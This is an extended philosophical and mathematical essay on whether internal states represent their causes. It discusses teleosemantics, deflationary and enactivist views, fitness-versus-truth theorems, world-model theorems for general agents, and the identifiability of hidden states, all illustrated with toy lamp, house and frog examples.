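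If responding reliably to something and causing something useful were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere. According to *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey's examples include the firing pin of a gun, which would represent whether someone has pulled the trigger, and rusting iron, which would represent water and oxygen. The firing pin is a particular problem for Dretske because gunsmiths put it there to respond to the trigger, so it also has a function. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that these results are absurd but doubts that Ramsey charitably interprets what scientists mean when they call a detector a representation.

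Ramsey thinks internal maps can represent, and the house agent shows why. It can work out a route on its map before it moves, much as a traveller does on paper, without needing an inner reader to interpret the map. Ramsey objects to counting states that only detect as representations. His objection depends partly on our intuitions about what counts as representing, and he admits that this makes some cases a matter of judgment.

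A relay explanation can still leave out something that helps predict the agent's behavior. Suppose someone disconnects the light sensor of the lamp agent that also uses a thermometer. If we traced only the path from light to lever, we would predict that the agent could no longer time its presses. If our explanation included the lamp, we would predict that it still could, because the lamp also gives off heat. That explanation also suggests that if the lamp began to hum, the agent could learn to use the hum too.

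Ramsey could answer that a complete wiring diagram would also predict all of this, but it would do so only after somebody had added a path for each new cue. It also wouldn't explain why those paths all lead to the same lever, which they do because every cue comes from the lamp. This reply to Ramsey is convincing for agents with several ways to detect the same thing, but it doesn't apply to the original lamp agent, which has only one sensor. The light at that sensor is enough to predict every press, including those under the prankster's torch, so here Ramsey seems to be right.

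### Covariation and truth

A different objection starts from the idea that content can be true or false. Neumann's *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it* (2026) gives the example of someone who sees a brown apple and represents it as rotten. The representation is true if the apple is rotten and false if it isn't. Hutto and Myin's *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) argues that covariation can't produce a state that can be true or false. As a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, covariation determines only when the internal state will occur.

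For example, when a first bright reading takes the lamp agent's *m* to 0.818, the lamp is off 18.2% of the time. Those cases are as much a part of the correlation between *m* and the lamp as the other 81.8%, and the correlation gives no basis for calling them mistakes.

Hutto and Myin call the resulting difficulty the *Hard Problem of Content*. Anyone who wants to explain content scientifically has to derive truth conditions from facts that don't already include them. They conclude that basic minds have no content. In their view, animals and people get by with skilled responses to their surroundings, and only people who have grown up within a culture of shared symbols have thoughts that can be true or false.

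Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accepts that covariation is not content. For example, the lamp covaries with *m* as much as *m* does with the lamp, but the lamp doesn't represent *m*. But he denies that theories of content ever relied on covariation alone. Dretske and Millikan added functions, which determine what counts as an error. If *m* has the function of indicating the lamp, *m* is in error when it is high and the lamp is off.

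When *m* fails in its function, its value doesn't match the state of the lamp, which is very close to what we ordinarily mean by inaccuracy. Someone could object that failing is not the same as being false, since a heart that stops has failed in its function without getting anything wrong. But unlike the heart, *m* has the function of matching something else. It may still not be true or false in the way a sentence is, since a sentence has a grammar and can serve as a premise in an argument. But as the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* points out, a state could lack the special features of language and still be a representation.

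Miłkowski also thinks that Hutto and Myin treat language too leniently. They accept that sentences are true or false, but if covariation is the only natural resource for explaining meaning, it is as hard to explain how sounds and marks get truth conditions as how internal states do. They can reply that people correct one another's use of words, whereas nobody corrects a frog. That is reasonable, but by replying this way they accept that something other than covariation can supply a standard of correctness, and it isn't obvious why only a community could supply one.

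### What an arctic fox needs

John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, also reserves representation mainly for human thought. He thinks people need representations to contemplate black holes or imagine Narnia, but not for most intelligent behaviour. An arctic fox, for example, can survive without thinking about what ice is. In his view, scientists who look for simple forerunners of human thought in animals' "cognitive maps" and "internal models" mistake competence for comprehension.

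Krakauer is surely right that the fox has no theory of ice, but the fox might still be wrong about whether a particular patch will bear its weight. Dretske's and Millikan's theories try to explain this sort of mistake. An internal state can stand for solid ice without giving the animal any idea of what ice is. Krakauer's example is therefore better evidence about how much the fox understands than about whether its internal states refer to anything.

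### The first representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a doubt about the appeal to functions. Wu asks how any physical system first came to have representations and argues that the main theories all begin with a system that already has them. Teleosemantics has this problem because it requires some other part of the system to use the selected state as a guide, and Wu thinks that a system using a state this way is already treating it as a representation. Natural selection itself doesn't raise the problem, because it needs no representations.

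If so, explaining how a system acquired one representation, R, requires assuming an earlier one, R\*. Explaining R\* requires assuming a still earlier one, and so on. Calling R\* innate only moves the question to the animal's ancestors. Wu distinguishes this regress from the ordinary gaps that every theory leaves. Geneticists could study inheritance before anyone knew what genes were made of, but nobody could explain how the first replicator appeared by saying that an earlier one had copied itself.

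Wu does not claim that the problem is insoluble, and invites counterexamples. Dretske's account of how pellets bring *m* to control the lever may be one. Each step is a physical change that can be described without mentioning content, and none requires an earlier representation. The agent needs wiring that rewards can strengthen, but that wiring doesn't have to represent anything.

Wu would ask why the finished state counts as a representation, rather than as a physical state with a particular history. This is a fair question, but much the same as Ramsey's. One can answer that the right history is what makes a state a representation, but people who disagree with that will reject the theory whether or not there is a regress.

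### What an adder computes

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, allows that scientists have good reasons to talk about content, but denies that facts about the system determine it. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, begins with a machine that adds. Imagine that it stores numbers as high and low voltages on its wires:

| | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 and 3 | 5 |
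| Symbols | 10 and 11 | 101 |
| Physical states | high–low and high–high | high–low–high |

Two mappings connect the rows. The *realization function* maps physical states to symbols, so that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. The *interpretation function* maps the symbols to what they stand for, here the numbers they name in binary. The machine adds because physical states that map to two numbers always cause a state that maps to their sum.

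The table doesn't show what the machine is counting. The same adder could total prices in a shop or visitors to a museum. Egan thinks scientific theories of vision and movement are similar in this respect. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she describes a theory of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from that of the target. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

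The lamp agent also fits this description. When a bright reading arrives, the agent replaces its current probability *p* with 0.9*p* / (0.2 + 0.7*p*), and it would do the same if it were monitoring a valve. On Egan's view, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function, the mechanism that computes it, and facts about what the internal states normally covary with. "The lamp is on" is a *gloss*, a description that helps people see how the computation gets the agent its food.

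A gloss still has to fit the facts, so nobody could reasonably say that *m* represents the Dow Jones index, since *m* doesn't track share prices. But several descriptions may fit, and the choice depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Someone studying how frogs live in a pond will probably say that a cell represents flies, while someone studying how frogs' eyes work may say it represents small, dark, moving things. If so, no further fact about the frog would settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander.

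Egan's view also accommodates the reply to Ramsey. She can accept that an explanation should mention the lamp, because the theory proper includes the fact that *m* tracks it. She denies only that the explanation needs *m* to refer to the lamp.

However, the mathematics needs interpretation too. If we count a low voltage in the adder as 1 and a high voltage as 0, the inputs in the table become 01 and 00 (1 and 0), and the output becomes 010 (2). Under this reading, the machine always adds its two inputs and then adds one more. The wiring has not changed, so the physical causes alone do not determine which function the machine computes. Egan recognises that both mappings need a justification. But if having to choose an interpretation makes the lamp a gloss, it is not clear why the mathematical function should belong to the theory proper.

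### Mistakes the agent can find

On Egan's account, content matters to the person explaining the agent. Mark Bickhard, another philosopher of cognitive science, requires it to matter to the agent as well. Bielecka and Miłkowski explain in *Representationalism and Rationality* that Bickhard tests theories of representation by whether they allow an agent to detect its own errors, which it can do by recognising when an action has not turned out as expected. Fodor had noticed that people and frogs differ in this ability. Macbeth may be startled by the mere appearance of a dagger, but he can find out his mistake, whereas a frog cannot tell flies from airgun pellets.

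The lamp agent fails this test because it doesn't learn from whether food pellets arrive. Under the prankster's torch, it would keep pressing the lever and getting nothing, and the failures would not affect *m*. A dark reading does lower *m*, but the agent then has a new estimate without registering that the old one was wrong.

The case changes substantially if the agent uses the results of its presses to update *m*. If it presses at 0.818 and gets no food, the lamp must be off, so *m* drops to 0, and the agent starts the next step with a probability of 0.1. Another bright reading from the torch would raise this only to 0.333, which is too low for another press. The result of the press has corrected the state that caused it. The accuracy of *m* now affects what happens inside the agent, even if nobody describes it.

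Egan could call this another computation and treat "finding out that the lamp is off" as another gloss. Bielecka and Miłkowski would reply that we need misrepresentation to explain why sensible agents fail. In their example, a student, Alice, waits at a bus stop, unaware that the bus company has cancelled the service. She would seem irrational if she had no false belief about the bus. So, similarly, would a dog that digs for a bone its owner has removed. This is persuasive if Alice and the dog really have goals and choose sensible means to reach them. A determined sceptic could treat the dog's goals as a gloss too, but it is harder to treat Alice's goals, or one's own, that way.

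Tracking alone doesn't meet Bickhard's requirement, but meeting it doesn't settle what a state refers to. When a press yields nothing, the lamp could be off or the dispenser could be empty, and the agent corrects *m* the same way in either case. The requirement is also so strict that, if Fodor is right about frogs, the frog's state lacks the content that Millikan and Neander have argued about for decades.

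### The thermostat

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the strip cools, it closes a switch that turns on the furnace. Dretske used this example in *Explaining Behavior*, and on his theory the strip has content. The manufacturer made it part of the switch because its bending indicates the room's temperature, so it has the function of indicating that temperature. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, the strip misrepresents the room as warm. Someone who appeals to functions could deny that the strip has content only by excluding functions that come from a designer, and Shea's account, for one, includes them.

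The appeal to distal explanations leaves the thermostat without content. Its switch depends only on the temperature of the strip, so anyone who knows that temperature can predict what the switch will do, with or without the candle. Mentioning the room adds nothing to the prediction.

The thermostat also lacks content by Bickhard's requirement. If the furnace runs out of oil, the strip stays cold and the switch stays closed, but nothing in the thermostat detects that the heating has failed. The thermostat works by negative feedback, since warmth from the furnace eventually opens the switch, but Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that a system can adjust itself this way without being sensitive to whether its representations are accurate. They look for a system that checks its model against several sources. A thermostat that compared two sensors and ignored the one near the candle would come closer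 to having content, though it is hard to say where content would begin.

All of these replies imply that the lamp agent that learns from its presses has content. Training gave *m* its function, and a failed press corrects *m*. If someone disconnects the light sensor just after a successful press, the agent will keep pressing until a press fails, because the lamp usually stays on from one step to the next. An explanation based only on the path from light to lever would not predict this.

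## Does successful action require an accurate model of the world?

Most of the views so far assume that accuracy and success go together. The lamp agent gets its pellets because *m* is usually high when the lamp is on, and the house agent reaches the bedroom because its map has the doors in the right places. If success always required accuracy, we could infer from an animal's or machine's success that it represents its surroundings fairly accurately. Two groups of mathematical results bear on this inference and seem to conflict. One suggests that evolution favours inaccurate perceptions, and the other that any sufficiently capable agent has learned an accurate model of its environment.

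### Pools that look the same

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, compares perception to the desktop of a computer. A file may appear there as a blue rectangle, but there is no blue rectangle inside the machine. *Objects of consciousness* applies the comparison to a lion. Something in the world makes us perceive a lion, but it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. Hoffman calls this view the *interface theory of perception*.

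His argument starts from evolution. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that what an animal gains from a situation depends on the animal, its current state and what it is doing, as well as on the world. Natural selection depends only on the gain. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough.

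Suppose that salt comes in six levels and that 0, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 0 eggs hatch at levels 1 to 6. The frog has only two percepts and must choose between two pools picked at random. If it perceives levels 1–3 as "low" and levels 4–6 as "high", its percepts don't help it choose, because an average of 5 eggs hatch in either kind of pool. If it perceives levels 3 and 4 as "good" and all others as "bad", it can expect 6.67 eggs to hatch, even though it cannot tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

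Hoffman and his colleagues also simulated the evolution of such perceptual systems. According to Berke and colleagues, systems tuned to payoff consistently took over the population, while systems that tracked the quantity itself died out.

### What the fitness theorem compares

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the argument into a theorem. They consider an organism with a fixed set of percepts, X, and a fixed rule for how states of the world produce them. The organism also knows how probable each state is beforehand and what each is worth to it. It can then use its percepts in two ways:

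- On the "Truth" strategy, it works out the most probable state of the world behind each percept and chooses the percept whose state is worth most.
- On the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages the payoff over all the states that could lie behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

Suppose one pool is murky, and from what the frog perceives, there is a 0.4 probability that the salt is at level 3, 0.3 that it is at level 1 and 0.3 that it is at level 6. Another pool is clearly at level 2, where 5 eggs would hatch. A frog using the Truth strategy treats the murky pool as level 3, expects 10 eggs to hatch there and chooses it, but on average only 4 do. A frog using the Fitness-only strategy compares the average of 4 with the 5 and chooses the clear pool.

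Fitness-only can never do worse on average, because it chooses the highest expected payoff by definition. The theorem is about how often it does strictly better, and so drives the Truth strategy out of a large population. If the payoffs and the prior probabilities are chosen at random, the probability of this has a lower bound, which *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives as

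(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. The bound is 1/3 for 4 percepts, 0.78 for 10 and 0.98 for 100. For three or fewer it guarantees nothing.

This result is weaker than the theorem's name suggests. The Truth strategy loses because it discards its uncertainty. A frog that kept the whole probability distribution over salt levels, and weighted the payoffs by it, would make exactly the same choices as Fitness-only, which Prakash and colleagues define by this calculation. Evolution might instead build in an expected payoff for each percept, so that the frog never computes anything about salt, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this, since the two frogs would behave identically.

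The bound also depends on choosing payoffs at random. Prakash and colleagues note that functions that only rise or only fall are a tiny minority of all possible functions. If six different payoffs are assigned to the six salt levels at random, only 2 of the 720 possible arrangements rise or fall throughout. They are also right that many real payoffs have a peak, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. But most of the 720 arrangements jump up and down from one level to the next, whereas similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects on an egg. We therefore can't infer much from the bound about how often Fitness-only would win in nature.

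It is also odd to use facts about organisms and resources to argue that perception hides such facts. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), avoids this by making the conditional claim that if perception involves inferring the state of the objective world, then a strategy that makes no such inference does better. That is a legitimate way to argue against a theory of perception, but it doesn't establish the interface theory.

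### A frog with two goals

The frog has needs besides laying eggs. In Berke and colleagues' example it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. Suppose the larvae in a pool are worth 10 at levels 1–3 and nothing at levels 4–6. The frog still has only two percepts and chooses between two random pools, sometimes to lay eggs and sometimes to eat:

| How the frog perceives salt | Average payoff when laying | Average payoff when eating | Total |
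|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 "low", levels 4–6 "high" | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Levels 3–4 "good", all others "bad" | 6.67 | 5 | 11.67 |

The frog whose percepts follow the amount of salt now does better overall. With more percepts available, a frog would also benefit from distinguishing all six levels, because no two levels have the same pair of payoffs. Levels 1 and 6, for example, are equally bad for eggs, but only level 1 has larvae.

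Berke and colleagues' argument relies on two premises, that perception serves many largely independent goals and that it doesn't change much when the goal changes. A stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. If the frog could switch to a different set of percepts whenever it got hungry, it could have one payoff-tuned system for each goal, and the argument would fail.

Like Marstaller and colleagues, Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution. Their agents start with random perceptual systems and forage for resources. As the number of independent payoff functions increased, the difference between payoff-tuned and veridical systems disappeared. Hoffman and Singh had considered multiple payoff functions but saw no principled reason why they would make perception more veridical. Berke and colleagues know of only two earlier papers on this point, one of them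 by Manolo Martínez (2019), and say both approach it from rather different perspectives.

A defender of the interface theory could average the payoffs over all goals and say that perception follows the average. Berke and colleagues reply that a frog needs to know how useful a pool is for what the frog is doing now. This reply is convincing because the average payoff in the example is the same at levels 1 and 4, so the average would be a poor guide to either laying or eating.

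The result is still weaker than full realism. A frog with six percepts can tell the six salinity levels apart without representing their order, because the percepts could work like arbitrary names. And it might perceive each pool as a combination of "good for eggs" and "good for food", which would fit all its choices as well as salinity does.

### Every good regulator

People usually trace the case for accurate models to a theorem in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. The theorem measures steadiness by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

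Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. It states only that some optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, so a regulator gains nothing by acting at random. The "model" is just this function from states to actions.

Suppose a gardener finds that closing the shutters keeps a greenhouse at the same temperature in sun, rain or frost. Always closing them is then an optimal policy, and by the theorem's standard it is a model of the weather, even though the action never varies with the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reject the theorem as evidence of a model for this reason in *General agents contain world models*. The regulation need not be useful either, since the temperature of a greenhouse that was always freezing would also have zero entropy.

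Control engineers later proved a more demanding result, the *internal model principle*. As Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, explain, it applies to controllers of linear systems that have to go on working when the system changes slightly. Such a controller must contain a model of the relevant dynamics. Consider a cruise control that has to hold a car's speed on a steady slope of unknown steepness. It can adjust the throttle *u* by

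*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + *k e*ₜ

where *e* is the difference between the desired and actual speed and *k* is a small positive number. When the error reaches zero, the throttle stays where it is, however far open that may be. "Stay the same" is also the rule that the slope follows, so the controller contains a copy of the slope's dynamics. A fixed throttle would work on one slope only. The controller needs the model because it has to cope with many.

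Weinstein and colleagues prove a version without probabilities. They call an agent and environment *surpriseless* if any two courses of action that leave the agent in the same internal state lead to the same sensor reading. If every joint state can be reached from every other, being surpriseless is equivalent to *bisimulation*. In a bisimulation, internal and external states can be matched so that matched states go with the same reading, and the same action leads from matched states to matched states. The house agent's map is an example if each room looks different. This condition is much stronger than ruling out a constant policy, but Weinstein and colleagues maintain that any assignment of meaning to the internal states is arbitrary and does not follow from their structure.

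### Where the decision changes

Richens and Everitt proved what they describe as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They ask what an agent must have learned if it still chooses well after the environment changes. They model these changes, known as *distribution shifts*, as interventions on the environment's variables. They measure performance by *regret*, the difference in expected payoff between the best possible policy and the agent's.

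Suppose, for example, that someone covers the lamp agent's sensor, and pressing the lever now gives a reward of 1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off. The bulb is unreliable, so turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability *p*. An experimenter tells the agent that she will turn on the switch with probability *q* and will otherwise unplug the lamp. The lamp will then be on with probability *qp*, so the agent should press only if *qp* is above 0.5. If it starts pressing when *q* reaches 0.625, we can infer that *p* = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

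If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, it can choose wrongly whenever the expected payoff of a press, 2*qp* − 1, is between −0.1 and 0.1. A change in its choice at *q* = 0.625 then shows only that *p* is between 0.72 and 0.88.

The recovered model is causal because the agent has to know what would happen under interventions. Suppose a dial also goes up whenever the lamp is on. An agent that had learned only the correlation would press the lever after hearing that the experimenter had turned the dial up by hand. A low-regret agent would not, because moving the dial doesn't light the lamp.

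Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments of the relevant kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of such interventions determine what causes the payoff and how, and how strongly, those causes affect one another. If the policies have some regret, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find low-regret policies.

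These conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, though the theorem assumes it is told which intervention has taken place. Its decisions must also not affect the environment, which is true of the lamp agent but not of most animals. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove that restriction, and they expect that agents able to cope with fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.

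### Asking an agent either-or questions

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities do not change over time. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as "go to the kitchen, then push the door", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

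The agent can be imperfect. Its *failure rate* is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent would reach a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 54% of the time.

The proof is a method for working out transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the door between the kitchen and the hall sticks, so that a push gets the house agent through with probability 0.7. We don't know this number, but we can give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

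- Turn left first, and then get through the door on at most *k* of ten attempts.
- Turn right first, and then get through the door on more than *k* of ten attempts.

The agent returns to the kitchen after each attempt. Its first turn commits it to one alternative, and so shows which one its policy favours. A perfect agent turns right when *k* is 6, because "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, and left when *k* is 7, because "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives the whole transition function.

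An agent with a failure rate above zero may change sides too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. At the point where it changes, the number of successes must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being that high or higher, and at least the same probability of being that low or lower. A standard inequality, due to Chebyshev, limits how far from the average such a point can be. For *N* attempts and a true probability *P*, it can be at most √(*NP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − δ)) successes away. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening turn adds one, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Dividing by *N* gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate *P̂*:

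|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is √(0.5/18), or about 0.167, at a depth of 21 (ten attempts) and √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, at a depth of 201 (a hundred attempts). At the greater depth, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.16. Agents that can pursue long enough goals must therefore encode accurate transition probabilities, even if they often fail.

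Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.0105. This is larger than the probability, so the agent might behave as if the transition never happened.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, although the environment was very small.

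### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless when *n* = 1, because the denominator is then zero, and a different proof could not fix this. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even rough limits on the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal *myopic* agent, meaning one whose goals must all be achieved immediately after a single action.

An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Suppose pushing the door works with probability 0.7 and pulling it with probability 0.2. An agent that wants to be in the hall at the next step will push. It would also push if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.3 and 0.2, so its choice doesn't distinguish these cases. An agent's choices under the either-or goals do distinguish them, because it must compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

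### Coin tosses and blindfolds

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A random agent could avoid committing itself by tossing a fair coin between turning left and turning right. On the either-or goals it would then succeed at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The agent must then turn one way more often than the other whenever one alternative is much more likely, and the change in its preference gives an estimate of *P*. The guaranteed accuracy is lower:

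| Depth of goal (*P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1) | Maximum error, deterministic agent | Maximum error, random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.167 | 0.355 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.079 |

The agent doesn't need to handle every complicated goal either. For deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. For example, if a perfect agent prefers two successes in a row to one failure, *P*² must be at least 1 − *P*, so *P* is at least 0.618.

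The result about partial observation is stranger, because the theorem still holds when every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can still achieve them by wandering at random until it happens to push the door while in the kitchen. Its only real decision is the first turn, and to get that right it needs the probability that a push works. As Cifuentes notes, the agent might achieve a goal without realising it, and a penalty for taking too long could make the theorem false.

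The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If all states look the same and the goals mention only observations, every policy does equally well, whatever the transition probabilities are. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions could be recovered from goals about observations in less extreme cases.

### Does the variety of goals explain the conflict?

The agents in the two groups of results face different tasks. The organisms in the fitness theorem make one choice for one kind of payoff, which they receive immediately. In this respect they are like the myopic agents, which don't need a model either. The agents in the other theorems have to handle many interventions or many multi-step goals. Berke and colleagues connect the two groups with simulations that start from Hoffman's set-up, in which they find that veridical perception becomes an advantage as goals are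 added.

Planning ahead can have the same effect even with a single goal. Suppose it will certainly rain tonight, and rain lowers the salt in every pool by one level. Today, five eggs would hatch at either level 2 or level 5. But if the frog waits until tomorrow, the level 5 pool will be at level 4, where ten eggs hatch, while the level 2 pool will be at level 1, where none do. A frog that perceives the two pools as the same can't know whether to wait.

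Hoffman could answer that fitness includes future payoffs, so percepts tuned to fitness would distinguish the pools. That is a fair reply, but it makes the contrast between fitness and truth much less striking. As an animal's goals become more varied and its plans longer, more differences in the world affect its fitness. Its percepts have to reflect those differences but can omit the rest. The variety of goals therefore explains most of the conflict between the theorems, as long as "truth" means distinguishing states of the world and predicting how they change.

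The original theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't entirely resolve the disagreement about perception, because it assumes that the agent already sees the states of its environment fully. Hoffman's claim that space, time and objects belong to our interface is about what those states are.

### Rooms or views?

The 2025 theorem takes the set of states as given. A researcher writes down the states, expresses the goals in terms of them, and then recovers the probabilities of moving between them. In the house, full observation means each room has its own view. When the agent pushes the door, the probability of getting from the kitchen to the hall is therefore the same as the probability that the hall view follows the kitchen view. Replacing "room" with "view" in the goals would produce the same choices and the same probabilities.

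The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent's policy encodes the transitions, but not what makes its states refer to rooms rather than views. A theory based on functions and one based on predicted experience could both accept this result. Cifuentes's version separates rooms from views, but by defining success in terms of real states, which the agent may be unable to recognise.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information a world model would, but they explicitly make no claim about whether the agent plans with such a model. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. In the terms of Baker and colleagues' survey, the theorem shows that the agent carries the information, but not that any part of the agent uses it as a model.

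### Tests with new goals

Whether an animal perceives a quantity or only its value is partly an empirical question, and an experiment with a new goal could help answer it. Suppose a frog has only ever used salinity to choose where to lay eggs, and that levels 2 and 5 have always been equally good for this. An experimenter puts food in pools at level 1 but not at level 6, then offers the hungry frog a choice between levels 2 and 5. If the frog perceives the amount of salt, it should tend to choose level 2. If it perceives only the value for eggs, it can't tell the pools apart and should choose at random. Varying the number of goals in the animal's history would show whether the variety of goals affects which of the two it perceives. In simulations, researchers could also vary how far ahead the agents plan, and check whether the trained agents represent states with equal payoffs differently.

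Extending the theorems to goals about observations would help with the disagreement over rooms and views. If an agent could achieve all such goals using only a model of how its observations follow one another, its success would not be evidence that it represented anything else. If an agent with limited memory needed hidden states in its model to achieve these goals, that would be some evidence that it represented those states, provided its observations were enough to identify them.

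Neither approach could test Hoffman's most radical claim. In the salt test, the experimenter checks the frog's choices against a salt meter, but relies on human perception to read the meter. Correct choices would show that the frog's percepts distinguish the same pools as the meter does. Hoffman could accept this and still say that salt, like the lion, is an icon on our own desktop.

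## How far can observed change identify its hidden causes?

An agent could observe its surroundings forever, learn to predict them perfectly and still be wrong about their hidden causes, because different hidden structures can produce exactly the same observations. Part of the dispute about reference is therefore the mathematical question of whether several structures fit everything the agent could ever observe. If they do, its success at prediction can't show which of them its states refer to.

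Very few structures fit the lamp agent's readings. Suppose an observer knows that the readings depend on a two-position switch that is equally likely to flip either way, but doesn't know the flip rate or the sensor's error rates. Over a long record, 55% of the readings are bright. Two successive readings are both bright 40.05% of the time, compared with 30.25% (0.55²) if they were independent, an excess of 0.098. For readings two steps apart the excess is 0.0784, so it is multiplied by 0.8 with each step. A switch that flips with probability *f* multiplies the excess by 1 − 2*f* at each step, so the flip rate must be 0.1.

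Going back one step gives 0.098 / 0.8 = 0.1225, the square of how far each position shifts the chance of a bright reading from 0.55. That shift is 0.35, so one position gives bright readings with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2.

The record does not show which of these positions is "on". An agent that swapped the two labels, together with their sensor probabilities, would store 1 − *m* instead of *m* and make all the same forecasts. This alternative seems harmless because it only swaps the positions' names, but in other cases the alternatives can differ by much more than names.

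### Velocity or the next position

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán worked out the rivals for *linear* systems in the early 1960s. In such a system, the next state and the output are weighted sums:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = A*x*ₜ + B*u*ₜ and *y*ₜ = C*x*ₜ

Here *x* is a list of hidden variables, *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and A, B and C are matrices of weights. A system is *minimal* if no system with fewer hidden variables responds to inputs in the same way. Kálmán proved that two minimal systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, T:

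*x*′ = T*x*, A′ = TAT⁻¹, B′ = TB, C′ = CT⁻¹

Two observers describe a trolley on a frictionless track. The first uses its position *p* and velocity *v*. At each step, *v* is added to *p*, and a push of strength *u* is added to *v*. The second uses *p* and *r*, where *r* = *p* + *v* is the position at the next step. The new *p* is then the old *r*, and the new *r* is 2*r* − *p* + *u*. Both descriptions predict every position correctly, whatever pushes the trolley receives, even though *v* is the trolley's current velocity and *r* is a position it has not reached yet.

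All minimal descriptions of the trolley have two hidden variables, and their A matrices have the same *eigenvalues*, the numbers that determine whether a system settles down, oscillates or grows without limit. The trolley's behaviour therefore identifies the number of variables and the eigenvalues, but not the quantities that the variables stand for. It identifies the number of variables only if the description must be minimal, because adding a variable for the trolley's colour would not change any prediction.

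### Grouping pasts by their futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, avoid having to choose coordinates by defining states in terms of observations alone. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

For example, suppose a beacon never flashes twice in a row, but after a dark step it flashes with probability 0.5. All pasts that end in a flash give the same probabilities for what follows, and so do all pasts that end in darkness, so the beacon has two causal states. An observer who remembers the last two steps instead of one predicts no better but uses more memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure memory by the entropy of the states, which is 0.92 bits for the two causal states and 1.58 bits for the three possible pairs of steps.

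They prove that any states that predict as well as the causal states must subdivide them, except on pasts that have zero probability. The causal states therefore need the least memory of any equally good predictor. They are also unique, because any equally good predictor that needs no more memory must match them one-to-one. These results apply to predicting the whole future. An agent that only has to predict a few steps ahead may be able to merge some of the states, just as agents with only immediate goals could do without a model.

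This is a strong result, but the states it singles out are not generally the hidden states of the environment. The switch has only two positions, but the lamp agent has infinitely many causal states, because *m* can take infinitely many values, each giving a different forecast. These states describe what the readings reveal about the switch, not the switch itself. Shalizi and Crutchfield also use "causal" in a very weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

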